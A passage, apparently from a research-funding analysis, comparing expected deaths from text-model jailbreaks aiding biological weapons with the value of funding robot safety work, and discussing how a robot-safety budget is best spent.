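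Different estimates of the risk from biological weapons can overturn this result. If text jailbreaks add 3,500 expected deaths a year, moving the two units causes 105 expected deaths a year and prevents at most 14, even with fast robot progress. If text jailbreaks add only 0.35 expected deaths a year, moving the units causes about 0.01 and prevents 0.4, even with slow progress. A better estimate of weapons uplift could therefore be more useful to the funder than a better forecast of robot sales. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the spending it could redirect.

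A funder also can't move effort between fields as freely as the example assumes, because a virologist can't easily start designing motor controllers. The Physical AI Safety Institute says that researchers with the right skills for robot safety now mostly work on making robots more capable. Recruiting them would take few people away from biosecurity. If a funder can pay them without cutting its grants for work on text jailbreaks, robot safety work can do less good than the table implies and still be worth funding.

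How the robot share is spent matters as much as its size. Many attackers could take over a robot through a stolen password or a software flaw, without a jailbreak, so spending the whole share on teaching robots to refuse would not stop these easier attacks. Secure updates and limits built into the hardware would be useful at every rate of progress in the table. But if robots learn to do laboratory work, speed limits will be little help, because a robot can use a pipette slowly. The money should then move to checking who is using the robots and what they are making.
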